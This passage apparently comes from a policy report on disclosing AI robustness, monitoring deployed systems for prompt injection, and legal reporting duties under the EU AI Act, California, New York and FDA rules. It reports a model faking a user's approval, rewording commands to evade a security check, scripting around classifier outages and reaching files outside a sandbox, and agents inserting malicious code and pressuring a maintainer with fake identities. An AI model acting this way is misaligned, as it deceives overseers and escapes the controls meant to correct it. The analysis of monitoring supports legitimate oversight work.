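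The case for secrecy is therefore strong for a working attack method that still has no fix, but weak for almost everything else. Customers need to know the affected version, the severity and the date of the fix, which are of little use to an attacker.

Some publishers withhold the wrong information. MLCommons removed the systems' names when it released *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, an early version of its jailbreak benchmark. Readers can learn that no system earned the top safety grade, but buyers can't find out which systems did worst. FAR.AI's disclosure is far more useful because it names the models and gives the cost of breaking them.

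### Who checks the developer's grade

If only the developer knows the details, it can call any weakness minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack, so they have a reason to grade jailbreaks leniently. The CJS scale also gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it secret, so a confidentiality agreement can lower the grade of the weakness it conceals. That score is reasonable while nobody else knows the technique, but the developer may not know if a criminal has found it too.

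Supporters of limited publication reply that overseers can check the grade without publishing the method. Government testers already see more than the public does. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can then measure what a model can do with no safeguards, which is the most that any jailbreak could unlock. Since June, Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its fixes for independent testing.

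Outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

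An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. METR had already shown why in its October review, when it told readers that examples missing from Anthropic's public report made the company's monitoring look weaker. An evaluator who can say this corrects the public's impression without revealing confidential details. A redacted report should also state what kind of material is missing and whether it would change the conclusion. If OpenAI freely used its right to request delays, a finding might appear only after customers had moved to the next model.

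Other arrangements leave the public with less. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for external auditors to report to a committee of each company's board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September. Buyers learn very little from hearing that the government tested a model if the tests are secret.

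Independent checks are a good answer to the objection that companies are grading themselves, provided that the overseer publishes a verdict in its own name. The Fable 5 episode fell short of this, because the statement that CAISI's researchers found Anthropic's old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic. Smaller suppliers, such as the firm that makes the email assistant, have no examiners stationed with them. Their customers could ask to see the details under their own confidentiality agreements, but would need to employ someone who can understand them.

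## The case for reporting continuously from monitoring after release

An examiner who checks the email assistant in March can vouch for it only as it was in March. By September, the supplier may have moved it to a new model, the customer may have connected it to the payment system, and attackers may have worked out which hidden instructions its filter misses. The March result of 6 failures in 600 is still accurate for the version tested, but the buyer needs to know about the product now in use. If there is a 10% chance each month of a change that matters, the chance that a result still describes the product after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

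Supporters of continuous reporting therefore want developers to keep monitoring their systems and correcting what they have published. Chen and Das compare this to car maintenance. A car passes crash tests before anyone buys it, but it still needs warning lights and regular inspections, and a repaired car can break down again.

AI products change after release. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis that found 44.9% of radiology AI devices on the US market had undergone software updates. Attacks can also improve while a product stays the same, as CAISI's tests showed.

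Some failures are also present on release day but don't appear in tests. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three CAISI workshops with more than 250 participants. They point out that most tests before release run in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets early access to frontier models, but GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* notes that some risks still appear only once companies and government agencies use a system.

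### The parts of a monitoring plan

Rao and colleagues found broad agreement that developers should monitor released systems, but little on how. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, what to compare it with, and what to do after an alarm. A supplier has to settle these questions before release, because it is hard to choose a fair threshold once the numbers look bad.

The supplier starts with indicators, which are measurements that should change if the system becomes less robust. For the email assistant, these might include messages sent to addresses the user has never written to, blocks by the mail filter, and complaints from users. Complaints alone are not enough, because a successful attack may leave nothing for the user to notice, and workshop participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

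Each indicator needs a baseline, or normal level, such as an assistant sending 40 messages a week to new addresses. The supplier should record a separate baseline for each type of customer, since a sales team writes to strangers far more often than a payroll office does. A baseline taken from live use may include attacks that nobody noticed, so the supplier should check a sample by hand.

A threshold determines when a change needs attention. If the 40 messages are independent, the weekly count will vary by about √40, or 6, by chance. A threshold of 60 would cause a false alarm roughly once in ten years, while a threshold of 45 would cause one every few weeks. Counts are the wrong measure for severe failures, because a single email containing the payroll should raise an alarm even when the weekly count is low.

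To let the supplier find out what happened, logs should record what the assistant read, what it did, which safeguards were on, and which model version was running. Without the version, the supplier can't tell whether a rise in failures came from new attacks or from a recent update. Rao and colleagues report that these records are often scattered across separate systems, which makes it difficult to reconstruct a single incident.

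People have to review the alerts, and the plan should say who reviews them, how quickly, and who may switch the assistant off. Human review is too slow to stop an email that the assistant sends within seconds, so it mainly helps to find the cause and prevent a repeat.

Reassessment triggers connect monitoring to the published profile. They should include changes the supplier makes to the product and events it observes, such as a crossed threshold or a newly published attack. Rao and colleagues list as open questions which triggers to choose, how often to test again and when to stop. A sensible default is to mark the affected result as out of date as soon as a trigger occurs, because the new test may take weeks.

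Finally, the supplier updates the profile. It should date each change and keep the old result visible, so that a customer can see, for example, that the failure rate rose from 1% to 3% and why. The supplier can monitor the system continuously, publish a summary each quarter instead of a live feed, and notify customers at once when a trigger invalidates something they rely on.

### A monitor that looks for inconsistent answers

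Most monitors of this kind need someone to supply the correct answer, which in live use often arrives late or never. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, avoid this problem with a tool called Clemont, which raises an alarm when two similar inputs have received dissimilar outputs. If a mail filter passes an invoice on Monday and blocks a nearly identical one on Tuesday, at least one decision is probably wrong, even if nobody yet knows which.

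Clemont stores every input x and output z. When a new pair arrives, it searches the history for any earlier pair (x′, z′) such that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and d(z, z′) > δ

where d measures distance, ε is the largest distance at which two inputs count as similar, and δ is the largest acceptable difference between their outputs. The tool passes all the matching earlier cases to a human expert along with the new one. It doesn't need access to the inside of the model, so a supplier that rents its model from another company could use the same method.

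Gupta and colleagues tested the Clemont monitor on image classifiers, using a mix of ordinary and deliberately altered images, and on data about people, such as loan applicants. Image classifiers trained to resist attack produced about four fifths fewer violations than ordinary ones on one collection of images and three quarters fewer on another, but only 8% fewer on a third. Robustness training is therefore worth doing, but every classifier trained this way still produced violations that would have gone unnoticed without the monitor.

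An alarm from Clemont proves that the model is not robust everywhere, but the absence of alarms is very weak evidence of robustness. Clemont can't detect an attack that resembles nothing in its history, or a mistake that the model makes consistently. The number of alarms alone can also mislead an operator. In tests on images damaged by fog, blur and similar effects, alarms usually became rarer as the damage got worse. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the badly damaged images no longer counted as similar to the originals, so the monitor stopped comparing them.

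The history also takes up memory and computing time. In the simplest version, the work for each new input grows in proportion to the number of past inputs. Laptops with 8 GB of memory could handle most of the experiments, but the one with the largest images, about 150,000 values each, required machines with 256 GB.

Gupta and colleagues plan a version for spam filters but have not yet tested the method on text. Email will probably be harder because similar sentences, such as "pay this invoice" and "do not pay this invoice", should sometimes lead to opposite actions. A monitor with a crude measure of similarity would therefore raise many false alarms.

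### Nine attacks among a thousand false alarms

False alarms are a problem for any monitor that looks for rare events. Suppose the email assistant handles a million conversations in a quarter, and 10 of them contain an attack. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will find 9 attacks but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real.

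In general, the share of alerts that are real is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where s is the share of attacks the detector catches, f is the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, and π is the share of conversations that contain an attack. Here π is 0.00001, so f dominates the result. A detector that caught every attack would find only one more. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%, or one harmless conversation in 111,000.

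A reviewer would need about 84 hours to check the 1,009 alerts at five minutes each. A second automatic check that dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones would leave the reviewer with about 8 attacks and 10 false alarms. It would also miss one more attack, and possibly more if both checks tend to miss the same kinds of attack.

The share of a detector's alerts that are real attacks can also change from month to month. During a campaign with 1,000 attacks in a million conversations, the original detector would raise about 1,900 alerts, 900 of them real.

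These figures make published incident counts hard to interpret. For the same quarter, one supplier could honestly report 1,009 suspected attacks and another 9 confirmed ones. A third that reviewed only a tenth of its alerts would confirm about one attack, and a fourth with no detector would report none. If a supplier improved its detector from catching 50% of attacks to catching 90%, its count would rise from 5 to 9 with no change in the danger. A buyer who chose the lowest count would favour the supplier that monitored least.

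A count therefore needs to come with the number of conversations observed, the share of alerts that people reviewed, and an estimate of how many attacks the detector missed. This estimate is the hardest to produce. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no attack, the 3/n rule still allows for up to 300 missed attacks per million conversations. The supplier learns more by planting harmless test attacks in the live system and counting how many the detector catches, although this only measures how well it catches kinds of attack the supplier already knows.

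With invented figures, a useful quarterly entry in the assistant's profile might read:

> From July to September, the supplier monitored 1,000,000 conversations with version 4.2, about 80% of the total. The rest were with customers who run the assistant on their own servers. Reviewers checked all 1,009 alerts and confirmed 9 attacks, one of which sent private data to an outside address. The detector caught 45 of 50 planted test attacks. The supplier did not change the alert rule during this period.

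The last sentence lets a reader compare this quarter with the next. The rule itself should stay private, because an attacker who knew it could stay just below the threshold.

### What monitoring found at Anthropic, and what outsiders found

Anthropic monitors its internal use of its models, and the September card for Fable 5.1 reports the results. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to finish a user's task.

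In one case, the software required a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 invented a quotation in which the user gave permission. In another, a faulty security check was blocking routine commands, and the model reworded a command so that the check wouldn't recognise it. A separate safeguard blocked that attempt. When the classifier that approves actions stopped working, a near-final version of the model wrote and saved a script to get around future outages.

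These cases support the argument for monitoring because they arose under conditions a tester might never think to create, such as a broken check or a classifier outage. The invented approval also shows how easily a monitor can measure the wrong thing, since an indicator that counted destructive operations without an approval on file could have recorded nothing unusual.

The rates are much less informative than the examples. "Fewer than 0.01%" could mean nearly 100 cases per million completions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many completions there were or what share of such cases its monitor misses. Anthropic thinks that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did. It also saw signs that Fable 5.1 more often distorts what users want when instructing other agents, but changes to internal safeguards and instructions could explain the difference.

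Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, long-term deception, or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests). These findings are weaker evidence than they would be for a model less able to hide its actions. In some of Anthropic's tests, the model was better than its predecessors at completing a hidden side task without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Rao and colleagues identified only one barrier specific to security monitoring, deceptive behaviour.

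Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught several other recent incidents. One partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials the model obtained files from outside the sandbox. The partner then searched for similar cases and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity because the model hadn't hidden its actions or changed anything outside the test. The Fable 5 discovery is still a good argument for keeping logs, since an evaluator can search them again once it knows what to look for.

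*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI's routine tests of agents from Anthropic and OpenAI produced evidence of attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agents had also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

A developer's own incident count is best read as a minimum. Anthropic says its automated behavioural tests have thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, both of which are increasingly common in customers' use. It also mentions two other observations by outside partners that it can't describe without a third party's permission. It considers both less worrying than the sandbox incident, but readers can't check that. A supplier that hires outside testers should get the right to publish at least that a problem was found and how severe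 it was.

### How completely people report failures of medical devices

Medicine has a much longer record of reporting failures after release. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a public database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI and found 943 reports in a dataset of 823 devices.

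Most reports lacked facts that an investigator would need.

| Information | Missing from reports on AI devices | Missing from reports on medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters because an AI device can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Nobody can use the reports to check for that problem if they omit the location.

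The reports were also concentrated in a few products. A microbe identification system and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the 943. The four largest product categories account for only 82% of the reports, which doesn't support Babic and colleagues' claim that fewer than five devices produced over 98%. The most-reported products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people used each device, and their manufacturers may have been the most conscientious about reporting.

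Part of the problem is the form, which classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. An AI device can deteriorate without any of these. If a hospital's patients gradually change, a diagnostic model may miss more cases each month even though no part of it has broken. The categories can also overstate harm. Both deaths in the data involved the glucose monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device.

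Recalls suggest that the FDA's database misses serious problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. For 22 of these, the researchers found no matching report in the database and no safety notice from the manufacturer in 18 European countries. An earlier analysis, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 5.8% of devices were recalled but only 5.2% had a reported adverse event.

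Not all of these gaps represent hidden harm. Ren and colleagues matched records by device and manufacturer name, which may have missed some reports. And a manufacturer that recalls a product before it hurts anyone has done well. But the results make it hard to assume that a device with no reports has no problems.

The system has still been useful. Of 266 reports in a study that *From model failure to system harm* cites, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses, and each of these gives a manufacturer something to investigate. But the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Reporting on general-purpose AI may be even less complete, because a patient can check a suspicious glucose reading with a second test, but a user may never find out that an assistant has forwarded a private email.

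### Privacy, cost and public weights

A monitor that looks for attacks in email has to read the email, including messages from people who never agreed to use the assistant. A store of everything the assistant has read would also attract thieves. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and note that timestamps may identify someone even in an incident report without names.

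The usual response to privacy concerns about monitoring is to collect less data. The supplier can log that the assistant wrote to a new address without keeping the message, delete routine records after a few weeks, or run the monitor on the customer's own servers and receive only totals. Some monitoring tools already report only aggregate patterns. These measures are reasonable, but they weaken security. A supplier that receives only totals may learn that nine attacks occurred but not how they worked, so it can't fix the weakness. A fair compromise is for the customer to keep the full record for a limited time and share individual cases with the supplier after an alert.

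Monitoring also requires computing power and trained reviewers, and workshop participants said that companies may not pay for it unless customers ask. Examining only a sample of conversations saves money. Sampling works well for detecting gradual deterioration, which affects many conversations, but badly for detecting rare attacks. A supplier that examined a random 10% of the million conversations would on average see only one of the 10 attacks. It would do better to check every high-risk action, such as a payment or a message to a new address, and sample the rest.

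A supplier that pays for good monitoring will find more incidents, so it may look worse than a careless rival. Rao and colleagues heard that companies have little incentive to report incidents. If suppliers also published the number of conversations they observed and the results of the planted attacks, buyers could see which suppliers had monitored properly.

Models with public weights are the hardest case. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards without the developer seeing. One workshop participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If the developer finds a serious weakness, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

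Supporters of continuous reporting reply that others can do part of the monitoring. A company that builds an email assistant on a public model can watch its own product as closely as any other supplier can, and a cloud service that hosts the model can look for misuse. Outside researchers can attack the same copy everyone else has and publish the results. Public information about how people use AI also helps. In March 2026, AISI published a monitoring method and an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out which tasks agents now perform.

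None of these parties can observe a criminal who runs the model on a private computer. Disclosure about that use has to come mostly from the developer's statement at release. The statement should describe what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, because the developer can't prevent such use once the model is released.

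## What law and official codes require developers to state, monitor and report

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new laws of California and New York require the supplier of an ordinary email assistant to publish how often the assistant follows hidden instructions. These laws put their main duties on suppliers of AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on developers of the most powerful models. As of December 2026, several of those duties have not yet taken effect.

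### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two groups of these systems. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The second covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, along with AI that serves as a safety component in them. An assistant that summarises email belongs to neither group, but it would fall into the first if its supplier sold it to rank job applications that arrive by email.

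The rules for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are delayed further.

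In the text that the Council of the European Union published, Article 9 requires the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, design them out as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against those it can't design out, and inform customers. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable".

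The same article makes a version of the acceptance criterion a legal requirement. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. The supplier of the recruitment assistant would not have to publish its thresholds, but authorities could request the documents behind them. It would also usually assess its own product, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by an outside body.

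Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a robustness profile. The provider must give customers instructions for use that state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it has tested and they can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. For example, if an assistant fails far more often with its mail filter off, the instructions should include this. Article 15 contains the underlying robustness and cybersecurity requirement.

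Article 13 does not mention a threat model, the number of attempts or a margin of error. A provider could report a success rate from a fixed list of old attacks and argue that it had complied. An authority could reply that the instructions must be "complete" and "correct", but would have to win that argument case by case. The public will be able to read many of these instructions, because Annex VIII requires providers of most Annex III systems to enter them in an EU database.

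The July regulation also changed the rules for customers that turn an ordinary assistant into a recruitment tool. Such a customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must tell the customer about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably include this restriction in their terms, which would leave customers with a provider's duties but without the information from the supplier.

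### Monitoring and serious incidents in the EU

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation that authorities, but not the public, can inspect. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a binding template for the plan. Under the July regulation, it will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need them. The European Union justified the change by saying that it lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation, but it may also make different providers' plans hard to compare.

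Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

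The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (one that affects people in several EU countries). The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

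Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident happened. If one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI. A recruitment assistant from OpenAI would therefore fall under the AI Office, but one from another company that uses OpenAI's model would fall under a national authority.

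The July regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The two articles probably bind almost nobody yet, because they apply only to high-risk systems and depend on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which the EU has postponed. The Act will also exempt most systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A supplier that replaces its assistant's model every few months could lose this exemption quickly, depending on how authorities interpret "significantly".

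One EU rule about the strength of safeguards already applies. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if the provider never intended such use, the ban can cover a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get this material from it without significant technical modification. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. An image generator with an easy, well-known jailbreak could be illegal. The provider doesn't have to publish the system's attack success rate, but it would need to know it to defend itself. Legal 500 gives the maximum fine for prohibited practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever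 is higher.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The AI Act does not specify how robust a system must be. Article 9 requires thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" and a residual risk that is "acceptable", but gives no number and no method for choosing one. A supplier that accepts one leak in 100 test scenarios and a supplier that accepts one in 10,000 could both claim to comply.

Regulators have a reasonable case for not setting a failure rate in the law, since the same law covers hiring software, lifts and medical devices, and no single rate would suit them all. The EU planned to supply the detail through technical standards, which experts can revise more easily than legislators can amend a law. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal) is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard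 covers. But according to the July regulation itself, the standards are late and their absence has made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time.

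Similarly, DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The European Commission responded with draft guidance and a reporting template, on which it consulted until November 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These examples clarify only half of the definition, because a drop in accuracy is reportable only if it also leads to one of the listed harms.

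As the regulators say, a general law can't set a single failure rate, but it could require every provider to tell customers which threshold it chose, why, and which attacker it tested against. The Act doesn't require this, so customers may have to ask for it in their contracts.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Specific rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most assistants, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents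 "without undue delay".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission and published in July 2025, turns these short provisions into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the provisions in another adequate way.

The Code requires a signatory to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, the evaluations, the safeguards and any external assessments. The signatory must explain why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. These requirements are more demanding than anything in Article 13. The signatory must update the report if something materially undermines the reasoning,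 and at least every six months for its most capable models. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

Signatories to the Code agree to look for evidence after a model's release that its risks have become unacceptable. The Code lists user feedback, bug bounties and incident reports as possible sources, and says developers should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. It doesn't set alert thresholds or a minimum share of conversations to examine, so the quality of monitoring depends largely on the developer.

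For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for the remaining harms. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73, and it matters because stolen weights could cause great harm later even if nobody has been hurt.

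The Code mainly covers large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so a developer could write an excellent Model Report with little about whether an assistant forwards private mail.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law.

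Both laws cover frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that both place additional duties on "large" frontier developers. These are developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither law covers the email assistant's supplier, because it rents its model. Because the threshold is based on computing power, a developer that trains an equally dangerous model with fewer operations also falls outside both laws.

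When a frontier developer in California releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators took part, and publish a general framework for managing such risks. Catastrophic risk here means a material risk of contributing, through a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer has to report a jailbreak rate only if it affects a risk on that scale.

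New York will accept a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must justify the redactions and keep records. These rules will suit companies that already publish long system cards, but they won't make the cards easier to compare, because neither state prescribes how to report an attack test.

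SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

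Only the last of these can require a report before anyone has been harmed. An invented user approval like the one Anthropic found in its internal monitoring might look like such deception, but Anthropic would have to report it only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would make that judgement first, and outsiders would probably never see the borderline cases it decided not to report.

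California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to inform the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, JD Supra reports. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. New York will require developers to report incidents to a new office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. PolicyRisk explains that this period begins when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. A developer may gain time by investigating slowly, although "reasonably believes" should prevent the most obvious delays.

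Large developers must also send both states regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in both states. California will publish anonymised annual summaries, which may reveal a pattern but won't help a buyer identify the model involved.

### Medical devices, where the rules are older

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. If the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, the deadline is five working days.

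The malfunction rule is broader than Article 73 of the AI Act because it requires reports of dangerous near misses even when no patient is harmed. Most reports made under it are public.

Two newer provisions come closer to continuous robustness disclosure. Since 2023, manufacturers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after release, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. A manufacturer may also ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to the device, the tests each change must pass and the expected effect on patients. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, while a change outside the plan may need one. A supplier of email assistants could similarly state in advance what would trigger a reassessment.

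### Voluntary frameworks and technical standards

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It asks organisations to evaluate and document security and resilience, and to record how far results may fail to carry over to new conditions and what residual risks remain for buyers and end users. The framework states the purpose of disclosure more clearly than most laws do, but NIST sets no pass mark and cannot penalise a company that ignores it.

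ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a management system for AI, and companies can be certified to it. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI risk, but not that its assistant resists hidden instructions. The ISO/IEC 24029 series bears more directly on robustness and describes ways to assess it in neural networks, including formal methods.

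The best precedent is ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It requires a manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, judge individual and overall residual risk, and tell users about significant residual risks. Article 9 of the AI Act has a very similar structure.

### Duties and deadlines compared

When an assistant leaks data, two broader EU laws matter as much as the AI rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, and its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Under the July regulation, high-risk systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

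| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, instructions for use (from December 2027) | Release of a high-risk system | At release | Customers | Public for most Annex III systems |
| AI Act, monitoring plan (in practice from December 2027) | Release of a high-risk system | Before release | Authorities, in the technical documentation | None |
| AI Act, incident report (in practice from December 2027) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | None required |
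| Code of Practice, Model Report | Release of a model with systemic risk | By release | AI Office | Summary at most |
| Code of Practice, incident report | Serious incident involving such a model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
| SB 53, transparency report | New or substantially modified frontier model | By release | The public | Public, with redactions |
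| SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if imminent | Anonymised annual summary |
| RAISE Act, incident report (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority if imminent | Report confidential |
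| FDA, device report | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | FDA | Mostly public |
| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerability report | Attackers are exploiting a weakness | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, 14 days after a fix for the final report | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Supplier must inform affected users |
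| GDPR, breach report | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority | People affected, if the risk to them is high |

### A leak of customer data

Suppose the company with 300 employees is in the EU and uses the email assistant for customer service. At 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, the supplier discovers that attackers have been hiding instructions in calendar invitations, a route of attack it had never tested. The assistant has sent the names, addresses and bank details of 2,000 customers to an outside address. The supplier tells the company at 15:00.

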